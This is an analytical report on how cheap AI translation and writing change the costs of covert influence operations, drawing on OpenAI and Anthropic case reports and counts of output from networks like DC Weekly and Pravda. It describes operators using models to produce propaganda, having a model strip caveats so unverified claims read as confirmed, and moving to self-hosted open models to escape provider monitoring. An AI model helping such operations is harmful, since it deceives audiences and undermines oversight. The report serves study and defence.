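The gap between open and closed models has narrowed since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at 93 days on 3 December for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi isn't expensive either; its developer charged $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

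A lag of three or four months on hard benchmarks probably means almost no difference in p for a 40-token comment in English. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models answer 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, using ordinary consumer hardware. How the character was written affected the replies more than which model wrote them. But the replies were all in English, and a version of one of the four models scored them, with no human raters to check its scores.

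The gap between freely downloadable and closed models may still matter in small languages. At the 2026 translation contest, the best freely downloadable model wrote in the wrong language far more often than the best closed one. A company that monitors the use of its closed model may therefore have more leverage over an operator who works in Kazakh or Belarusian than over one who works in English.

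Some operators have already switched to running models themselves. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes CopyCop as running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, and Icard and colleagues found further evidence of Llama models in the style of CopyCop's articles. Others still use ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers can catch them. In a summary published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Musser predicted that small campaigns might knowingly take that risk.

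The fixed costs help explain why. Suppose it costs $600 to adapt an open model until 85% of its drafts are usable, and the provider of an equally good closed model detects 0.1% of drafts. The open model is then cheaper only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 drafts. LKM's 8,913 articles and the Bangladeshi operator's 3,300 items are far below that, although articles take longer to review than tweets. Training a new model from scratch, at $4.6 million, would pay for itself only after about 410 million drafts.

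### From one language to ten

The following example extends the 2023 model to translation. Its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real campaign.

An operator wants to publish 10,000 messages in ten languages, including its own, for a total of 100,000 posts. People can write all of them at 44 cents each, or write only the 10,000 originals and have a model translate them into the other nine languages for a tenth of a cent per translation. The operator can also pay someone to check the translations. If checking is five times faster than writing (α = 5) and 90% of the translations are usable (p = 0.9), each usable translation costs ($0.44/5 + $0.001)/0.9, or 9.9 cents.

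| Method | Originals | Nine other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | $4,400 | $39,600 | $44,000 |
| Translation without review | $4,400 | $90 | $4,490 |
| Translation with review | $4,400 | $8,900 | $13,300 |

Reviewing every translation triples the operator's bill. It adds almost 10 cents per post to remove a one-in-ten chance of a bad translation, or about a dollar per bad post avoided. A clumsy comment that nobody reads does less than a dollar's worth of damage to the operation, but a mistake that exposes the whole network could cost far more. It would therefore make sense for the operator to review a fake newspaper's front page but not the comments.

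Wages realistically vary by language. Doppelganger's translators earned about twice as much as Cyber Front Z's commentators. If foreign-language staff cost twice as much, writing everything by hand costs $83,600 and translation with review costs $22,100. The saving is then $61,500, double the $30,700 saved at equal wages. Translation without review still costs $4,490 because it employs no foreign-language staff.

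Reviewed machine translation is less of a break with the past than its price suggests, because the operator still has to find an Estonian speaker. Writing 10,000 posts in Estonian at 15 an hour would take that person about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. Reviewing 10,000 machine-translated posts would take about 150 hours, or one month.

The results are fairly sensitive to the speed-up, α. Professional post-editors often charge about half the full translation rate, which suggests an α closer to 2. Translation with review would then cost $26,500 at equal wages. With the same speed-up, an older translation program whose output was usable only half the time would have saved nothing, which may be why operators kept hiring people long after Google Translate became free.

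### Content's share of the budget

The estimates so far cover only content. If the $44,000 spent on content is 20% of a $220,000 budget, translation without review cuts the total by 18% and translation with review cuts it by 14%. The table shows how these percentages change with content's share of the budget.

| Content's share of the budget | Total saving with review | Total saving without review |
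|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 35% | 45% |
| 80% | 56% | 72% |

The choice of row, which sets content's share, matters much more than the choice of column, and that share is harder to find. If accounts often cost more than content, as Musser thought, content's share is often below half. The Company paid fees to African and Latin American editors, so it was probably near the top of the table. A troll farm that rarely buys advertising would be further down.

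When foreign-language staff are expensive, content takes up a larger share of the budget and translation saves more. With the doubled wages above and the same $176,000 for distribution, the whole budget is $259,600, and reviewed translation cuts it by 24%.

More recent models of influence campaigns focus on distribution but leave out its price. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates campaigns on a social network of up to 100,000 AI-driven users. In the simulation, a post has no effect until the platform shows it to someone, so doubling the number of posts need not double their effect. The paper measures how far the simulated users' opinions moved, but those measurements can't be converted into dollars or into shifts in real people's opinions.

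Volunteers are one way around the distribution limit. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub uses AI to write thousands of versions of a message and real supporters post them from their own accounts. The supporters already have friends and followers, so the organiser doesn't have to build an audience. This suits a domestic party or company with willing members. But a foreign government would have to recruit locals without revealing itself, and would need people who can talk to them.

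### Audiences that were not worth it before

Machine translation might matter most for languages that an operation used to ignore. For example, a sponsor might be willing to pay up to $3,000 to put its 10,000 messages in front of Estonian speakers. Writing them by hand would cost $4,400, so the sponsor wouldn't bother. At $989, reviewed machine translation would make the campaign worthwhile.

Anthropic describes the same logic in cyber attacks, where AI lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the payoff about the same, so attackers go after targets they used to skip. The comparison is imperfect because a hacker who gets into a small company's network has something to sell, while a propagandist who publishes in Estonian may have no readers.

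Accounts and distribution also cost money in each language. After paying for translation, the sponsor can spend at most $2,011 on them before Estonian stops being worthwhile. In the example above, distribution cost $17,600 per language, which rules Estonian out even if the text is free. The sponsor can enter the market only if it can reuse most of the accounts and distribution it already has.

The cost of fake accounts alone would not stop a campaign. The University of Cambridge researchers tracked the price of the text-message codes that platforms require for new accounts. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in Britain and 26 cents in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. At those prices, verifying 200 accounts would cost $52 in the United States and $986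 in Japan, which is about as much as 10,000 reviewed translations.

The accounts often don't need to be local. Someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about an American election, and most users will never notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show their phone numbers, so operators need numbers from the target country. The researchers found that in the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

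Getting people to look is a separate expense. Doppelganger paid about $2.75 per click for its Facebook advertisements, so $2,011 would buy around 730 visits. LKM used little paid distribution, put all its sites on shared hosting and registered the domains within ten weeks. This must have made each extra language cheap, but few real readers responded. An audience is worth $3,000 to a sponsor only if it sees the messages, so a sponsor who skips distribution to save money also gives up most of that value.

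### Saving the money or producing more

An operator whose content costs fall by 70% can keep the difference or spend it, and the choice depends on who makes it. A contractor on a fixed fee can cut its translators and keep their wages, so the sponsor saves nothing. If the sponsor pays by results and measures them in posts, as the Social Design Agency's client seems to have done, the contractor will produce more posts. Musser pointed out that a government department might do neither, since its managers may gain status from a large staff.

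Some networks have clearly chosen volume. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 6.3 million articles in 2025 on the nearly 300 sites of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. At Doppelganger's lowest rate of about $9 an article, they would have cost $57 million, more than four times Project Lakhta's annual budget. The $57 million should not be counted as a saving, because no sponsor would have paid it and most of the articles would not have been written if they had cost anything.

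*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, examined covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The number of posts halved, while the number of accounts stayed in the thousands. But the median pro-Russian account went from posting in two languages to six, probably with the help of AI translation, and the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for part of each day, as if their owners were asleep. Operators seem to have used their savings to make the accounts more varied and harder to detect, rather than to post more. The study excluded accounts that spread a single story and then disappear, whose operators are the most likely to have chosen volume.

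Economists have modelled what happens when everyone chooses to produce more, though not specifically for propaganda. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume that AI replaces workers in making low-quality content but works alongside them in making good content, so cheap AI shifts production towards the low-quality kind. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), readers get less out of the market as the total amount of AI content grows. If that loss is large enough, cheaper production leaves society worse off even though prices fall. Neither model has been fitted to real influence operations, but both suggest that when an operator quadruples its output, its rivals and commercial marketers will have done the same.

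On X, the extra languages have not brought much of an audience. The typical account in the Two Six study got one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year with tens of thousands of followers. They averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, though some responses came from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of posts from these high-follower accounts contained original content, compared with 10% across the whole group.

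## AI companies' case reports: what operators use the models for

The cost models assume that an operator uses a language model to write posts or translate them. OpenAI and Anthropic can check this because they see what an operator types into ChatGPT or Claude and what the model returns, often before anyone publishes it. Once the material leaves their service, the companies have to search for it on websites and social media like any other investigator.

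Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations in the two and a half years to October 2026. Anthropic described nine in September 2026. Both companies found a lot of translation, but operators also used the models to edit news, grade employees and write to their bosses.

### Translation in OpenAI's reports since 2024

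*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI's first report on the subject, shows that operators were already using ChatGPT to translate. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that also paid students to translate, used OpenAI's models to translate and edit articles in English and French and to write comments in five languages. According to *OpenAI and Meta push back against covert influence ops*, an Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media, used them to write and translate long articles, headlines and tags for its website. OpenAI concluded that its models had not significantly increased the audience of any of the operations.

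None of these operations had switched entirely to AI. Ben Nimmo, who was investigating influence operations for OpenAI, said they were mixing human and machine text. He said AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but they still struggled to reach people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024).

Unlike the Iranian operation, which published on its own website, a Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sponsored Discontent" was placing translated articles on other people's websites by February 2025. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Nimmo called it the first Chinese operation known to have translated long articles into Spanish and published them in Latin America. The articles criticised the United States, and according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), mainstream outlets ran them under an individual's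 name and sometimes a Chinese company's. Some ran as sponsored content, so the operators had probably paid for them to appear.

In this case, ChatGPT replaced a professional Spanish translator, who would have charged about $60 for 500 words. If the outlets' fees were close to the $2,500 that the Company, the Russian network once run by Prigozhin's associates, paid for an article in Argentina, translation was a small part of the cost. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four on the Breakout Scale. The same operation's social media posts attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, got hardly any response.

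Other Chinese operators have kept to social media. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group that prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for posts in English and Chinese, and used them to pose as Americans who objected to data centres. With ChatGPT, the group did not have to find people who could write like Americans from various walks of life. CyberScoop noted little sign that anyone outside the group's own network took notice.

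### One editor in place of a newsroom

LKM, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, most closely resembles the operation assumed in the cost models. It had Claude write articles from scratch and rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant to suit each country's readers. Sometimes it slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added politics to apolitical stories. Every prompt specified the same format, including the number of links, so that software could publish the results.

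Doppelganger's student translators each translated three to five articles a day. At that rate, LKM's 8,913 articles would have taken one person seven to twelve years and, at the students' wages, cost roughly $80,000 to $134,000. LKM would also have had to find writers for about 20 languages. Claude did the reporting, rewriting and translation, though an advertising agency is unlikely to have hired most of the people this work would otherwise have required. People still had to set up the sites, choose the slant and find the clients.

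Anthropic saw signs that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm who had paid. Only 318 of the articles, or one in 28, were about the Congo. Many of the others probably served to make the sites look like real newspapers and to raise them in search results, as filler about sport and celebrities did for Doppelganger. Cheap text makes such padding affordable. The padding had brought LKM few readers when Anthropic closed the account, but Anthropic thinks it acted before the network could build an audience, so nobody knows whether the sites would have found one.

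Russian state media already had an audience. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were each running something like a one-person news desk:

- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency.
- A contractor turned material from Telegram channels into Latin American Spanish, both for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that passed for independent.
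- An employee of a state-owned outlet turned newswire copy and statements from the Defence Ministry and the SVR into tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

Anthropic gave fewer details of the fourth user's work, but found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

Claude did the work of a translator and a sub-editor, translating copy and then trimming and rewriting it for publication. Professional editors still decided what to run. Anthropic judged that the users' output would normally take a trained team, but it did not publish figures for how much each user produced before and after adopting Claude. It also could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through the model. The published items that its investigators matched to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air.

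In one of the state-media operations, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A human employee might also have complied, but could have refused, resigned or told a journalist. Replacing employees with software reduces the number of people who know what the sponsor is doing, and that secrecy may be worth more to the sponsor than the savings on wages.

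Commercial work can also cover some of an operation's staff and software costs, so political clients don't have to pay for all of them. A Kenyan operator who produced political tweets in batches of 50 used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. OpenAI (2025) found that the people behind Stop News, who promoted a supposed news outlet called Newstop Africa, also made advertisements for what looked like Russian companies, including ads for unlicensed online gambling.

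Some operators used models for tasks other than translation. The Kenyan operator was addressing other Kenyans. One person in Gaibandha, a district of northern Bangladesh, generated fake news in Bengali for rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts. Most of this group's output was in Persian, and its members could have written it themselves. Models cut the cost of both translation and writing for foreign operators, but they also make writing cheaper for the domestic groups those operators compete with.

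### Paperwork and supervision

Much of what operators typed was about running their own organisations. The Russian speaker who supplied material to Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic had Claude write job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then scored the staff's articles against a list of criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep. Claude refused one request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

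The station's staff presumably wrote in French, the country's language of government and much of its press. The operator may have read French well, but a manager who doesn't can now use a model to judge the staff's work, which used to require a bilingual deputy. The Burke Institute's promoter saved the same kind of labour by repeatedly asking ChatGPT for Russian summaries of German, French, Polish and Turkish channels. Sponsors also have to read what their own operation is publishing, although most discussions of cheap translation are about writing for foreigners.

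The operators of a radio station in Bangui used Claude for some of the scriptwriting and personnel work. The station still had journalists, and an operator on the ground still negotiated with the national broadcaster for airtime. Anthropic rated the operation a Four because the material went out daily on FM radio and other local outlets carried it. But the station had a frequency and listeners years before its operators had a language model. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner had found that Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017.

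Three Iranian state institutions used Claude largely for planning, and their staff had it write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and lists of targets. They included the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which works through cultural attachés abroad, and a propaganda office that ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The operators also used Claude to help turn official intelligence bulletins into posts in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to reach 20 languages.

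Anthropic thought that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. The Mashhad group still used dozens of activists to repackage material from the security services, and it paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic gave the three operations a joint rating of Three, in part because channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards were spreading their content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service with a Persian-speaking audience. The rating therefore doesn't show that anyone read the Malay or Spanish material. Writing a plan for 20 languages also takes much less effort than carrying it out.

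An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to draft testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and to compile files on European legislators and journalists. Anthropic could not confirm that these documents had reached the people they were meant for. The operator also ran about 300 fake accounts. Anthropic rated the operation a Three.

Operators also use the models to write about their own work. In 2025 a Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review" had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how its staff had set up and run the operation. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI found that the review closely matched the network's behaviour on social media. The operation also had ChatGPT write comments criticising a Taiwanese video game, then an article claiming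 that the game had provoked a backlash.

In "Dark Clark", the Russian half of OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, the operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superiors. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with its models. They did use ChatGPT to translate and edit some material, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). They also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

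People in Latin America did much of the writing. The operators used the name Mia Clark to hire and pay researchers for a "Social Research Center", which was supposed to study the region's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded that the researchers "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Levchenko had similarly recruited a writer in Tokyo for a newsletter that did not exist. Hiring people gave the centre real employees with real names, which a language model could not have provided even though it could have written the articles for a few dollars.

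Dark Clark had its greatest success with a story that began in Peru. By the operators' account, in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and emailed Peruvian schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation a Five, its first at that level. The email was probably no more than a page of Spanish, and the story worked because the operators knew what would anger Poles.

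OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The press stories and the politician's reaction are easy to check, but the claim that schools obeyed and sent back photographs comes from the operators' own reports. The operators also claimed to have invented a story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, another name for the Company. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. If it was, their claim to the Milei story may have been true, and the operation belonged to an organisation that spent about $750,000 a month in 2024.

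### Mistakes that gave foreigners away

The operators of the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the institute's website, as well as German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), but not the website's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong person's name. The site attributed a study of migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Copying let the operators publish research without paying researchers or using AI.

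"The Svetofor coalition" appeared on this website, so some other translation program probably made the mistake. A passage about Germany on the same site may contain another trace of Russian. It calls the country "it" in one sentence and "she" in the next: "And she needs politicians whose first loyalty is to the German people". The Russian word for Germany is feminine, but English writers used to call countries "she" as well, so this is weak evidence by itself. The biography of the "American Observer" channel, with its "unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", is much stronger evidence. One of the promoters had made that channel's profile picture with ChatGPT, so the operators had a far better translator available but apparently didn't use it.

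These mistakes helped to identify the writers as Slavic speakers, but OpenAI's investigation began with social media posts that its own model had generated, which led it to the website. Anthropic identified the Iranian institutions partly because their staff kept telling Claude their employers and jobs. Operators who use closed models may now reveal more about themselves through their prompts than through bad grammar.

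Fluent writers also leave evidence of their connections that better translation would not hide. The People's Mojahedin's posts replaced the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". On 11 September 2025, several of LKM's supposedly unrelated newspapers published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

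The Burke Institute was elaborately constructed, but its posts typically got few views. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three, mainly because of its Telegram channels. The institute claimed partners and experts it did not have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that UNICEF, for example, denied being a partner. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

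### Articles that editors accepted

"Bogus Bylines", the Iranian half of OpenAI's October report, provides the best evidence that a model's English can help an influence operation win readers. The operation's members invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), they wrote their prompts in Persian and received text in Persian and English. ChatGPT revised the articles and wrote the cover letters to editors.

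Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper. Antoniuk reported that another outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

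ChatGPT saved the operators very little labour. They placed six or seven articles a month, and one of Doppelganger's students could have translated all 100 in 20 to 33 working days, for $900 to $1,500. The operators could have afforded that, but a student in Tehran might not have written English that an American editor would accept. Hiring an American to polish the articles would have meant telling one more person about the operation, or inventing a cover story as the Internet Research Agency did for the writers of PeaceData. With ChatGPT, the operators could get competent English editing without doing either.

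Some of the placements are less impressive than they sound. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review such posts before publication. Facebook follower counts also don't show how many people read a particular article. Still, the outlets that chose to run the pieces gave the operation free distribution, which is usually the expensive part. Small publications need copy, and a clean, free article saves them money too.

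The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles a Four and the comments a Two. It thought the operation looked like a commercial firm's work but could not identify the firm. The operation had continued after being exposed in March, when Meta broke up an Iranian campaign and came across the name of one persona, "Michael Harrison".

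### Where the audiences came from

The table compares the main cases. "Not rated" means that Anthropic gave no Breakout category.

| Operation | Languages | People who remained | Known output | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM | About 20 | Agency staff, number unknown | At least 8,913 articles | Two |
| Russian state-media desks | Russian, Spanish, English | Four users and the outlets' editors | No total | Not rated |
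| Iranian institutions | Six, with 20 planned | Three users and dozens of activists | No total | Three |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Probably French | One operator and the station's staff | Daily broadcasts | Four |
| Burke Institute | Mostly English, some German | At least two operators | No total | Low Three |
| Dark Clark | Russian, probably Spanish | Operators and paid local researchers | More than 60 articles, many by the researchers | Five |
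| Bogus Bylines | English and Persian | Operators, number unknown | Almost 100 articles, plus comments | Four for articles, Two for comments |

Access to established media explains the operations' ratings much better than output does. The operation with the most languages and articles has the lowest rating, while Dark Clark has the highest, though its operators seem to have used a model for relatively little of what they published. Anthropic found that content reached the widest real audience when state media broadcast it. OpenAI similarly found that, among the 30 operations it examined, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported the same pattern among the campaigns in the October report.

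This finding is partly true by definition, because an operation that places an article in a mainstream newspaper gets a higher Breakout rating than one that stays on social media, however few people read the article. A popular Telegram channel could easily have more readers than a small Florida newspaper. Operations with media contacts may also have more money and better staff, which would help them in other ways.

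Comparisons within a single operation avoid some of these problems. Sponsored Discontent and Bogus Bylines each used ChatGPT for both articles and social media comments. In both cases the comments drew almost no likes or replies, so the operators gained little from cheap, fluent English in the comments. The articles did reach outlets that already had readers, but neither case report includes a count of how many people read them.

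Even apparent successes on social media need checking. One X account in an operation that OpenAI called "VAGue Focus" had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014, tweeted for three days under another name and then went silent for almost a decade, so its followers probably hadn't followed it for the operation's content. OpenAI rated the public part of the operation at the low end of Category Two.

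Translation can still help an operation reach more people when operators use it to persuade an editor to publish their material for free, as seems to have happened with Bogus Bylines. It helps less when the operation has to pay for placement anyway, as Sponsored Discontent probably did, or already owns the station.

### What the companies don't see

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its nine as the most notable and novel activity it found, warning that they are not typical misuse. Readers can't use the published cases to estimate how many operations use the models for translation or how many operations fail. The selection could mislead in either direction, because dull or unsuccessful operations may go unreported and the most careful operators may go undetected.

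The companies also have an interest in how they present these cases. A low rating can reassure customers and regulators that misuse does little harm, while a dramatic account of what one user achieved can advertise the product. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI wants to build data centres in the United States, and so had a stake in the issue when it exposed Chinese posts opposing them, but also that the company had not claimed foreigners were driving the opposition. OpenAI's Category Five rating for Dark Clark is some evidence of candour, because the company could have kept quiet about an operation that got so far.

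Each company sees only what people do with its own models, so an operation that made little use of ChatGPT or Claude may still have used a lot of AI. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was the work of an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z", so each company had seen only part of what that actor was doing. The Bangladeshi operator asked Claude for 1,500 image descriptions and presumably used another company's model to make the pictures.

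Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see what operators do when they run open models on their own computers. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation that found groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. If the operators who produce the most cheap text have moved to open models, the cases that the two companies publish will make paperwork and editing look more important than they are, and mass posting less important.

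The most serious gap in these reports for estimating costs is the lack of budgets. A prompt can show that an operator wanted a job description, but seldom what the job paid. When Anthropic says that a model did the work of a team, it is comparing the output with a hypothetical payroll. The little financial evidence available comes from outside the AI companies. Lautman recounts that in July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions among Politology's expenses in the Central African Republic. Subscriptions for one coordinator would have been a trivial expense for an organisation that had 98 operatives on its payroll two years earlier.

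## Counts of published output: what networks did before and after adopting AI

The AI companies' reports seldom cover what an operator published before it started using AI. Researchers who collect articles and posts from the open web can count everything a site published over several years, but they usually have to infer when it switched to machine-written text. When text gets cheaper to produce, an operator might publish more, add languages or improve quality, and the counts help distinguish these responses.

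### DC Weekly's switch to a language model

In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet and had fake journalists, belonged to a Russian operation. Most of its articles were ordinary news, which made the site look credible when it published an occasional false story, such as the claim that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, and so did members of the US Congress.

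In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. They had downloaded the archive before the exposure, when the operators had no reason to alter it. The publishing software numbers articles in sequence, and the numbering had few gaps, so the record is nearly complete.

The researchers found that the site switched to AI on 20 September 2023. Until then, it copied other outlets' stories word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, changing at most the name of the source. From that day on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article from the first day ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox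 News.

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The baseline is the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the change. Judging by the totals, output rose from roughly 65–80 articles a day to 160–195.

DC Weekly had no writers to replace, and copying and pasting an article already took almost no effort, so cheaper writing probably doesn't explain this. The model probably helped by making it easier to choose stories. Its notes, left in the articles by accident, show that it was scoring source stories for importance. It gave 75 points to a Fox News report about alleged abuses at the IRS. Automatic scoring would have saved somebody the work of choosing stories by hand.

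The model also let the site draw on more sources. A copied article keeps the slant of its source, so the operators had been limited to outlets that already shared their politics. Now they could have the model rewrite mainstream stories in what one leaked note called "a cynical tone" and translate stories from Russian state media into English. Translation therefore contributed to the increase by supplying more material, not by reaching a new audience.

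Wack and colleagues studied only one site, had nothing to compare it with, and could not rule out that the operators changed something else in September 2023, such as the number of staff.

Their measure of breadth is harder to interpret. They used a statistical model to identify 28 topics in the articles and estimate each topic's share of each article. They calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

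However, this average measures the mix of topics within each article. A site with 28 articles, each about a single, different topic, would score zero. The increase might mean only that GPT-3 added more background to each story. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site covered more topics.

The subjects changed too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, but both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the model may have scored them highly.

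To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Matching the copied articles was a good result for GPT-3, because professional partisan writers had written them. But GPT-3 did not improve on them, even in English, its strongest language.

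None of this measures DC Weekly's audience. The stories that spread widely were ones the operators had carefully made up, and the rewritten news served as a backdrop for them. Several similar sites appeared within months of the exposure, which suggests that someone was satisfied with the approach. The CopyCop network, which also uses AI to rewrite news, has since expanded well beyond English. Recorded Future (2025) found that it had added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili that year.

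### Fifteen million articles

The Pravda network is the largest case by volume. It grew out of sites that TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, had run since 2013 to collect local news for Russian and Ukrainian cities. After the 2022 invasion, TigerWeb added sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In June 2023 it began publishing for Western countries, with one site each in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. None of the sites produces original material. They all copy Russian news agencies, Telegram channels and official websites, so the main change in 2023 was that the company began translating what it copied.

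VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, named the network Portal Kombat and published the first detailed report on it under the same title. *Portal Kombat* (2024) counted 152,464 articles on the network's five Western sites in less than three months. The agency identified machine translation from its mistakes. An article taken from TASS about a trip by France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, called her "the Column", which her surname sounds like in French, and referred to her in the masculine. Some videos on the network's social media accounts still had Russian titles.

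The most recent count comes from the Finnish company CheckFirst, whose *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages by 28 October 2026. The table below combines the two sources.

| Period | Articles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June to 19 September 2023 (five sites) | 152,464 | 1,700 |
| June 2023 to December 2024 (all sites) | About 3 million | 5,500 |
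| 2025 | 6.8 million | 18,600 |
| 1 January to 28 October 2026 | 5.2 million | 17,300 |

The network's output grew about tenfold and then levelled off. Language models kept getting better and cheaper after 2025, but the network published slightly less per day in 2026. This makes sense if translation costs no longer limited its output. A site that only copies cannot publish more than its sources do, and by early 2025 the network already had sites for most of Europe. The EU also sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, though the sanctions did not stop it from publishing.

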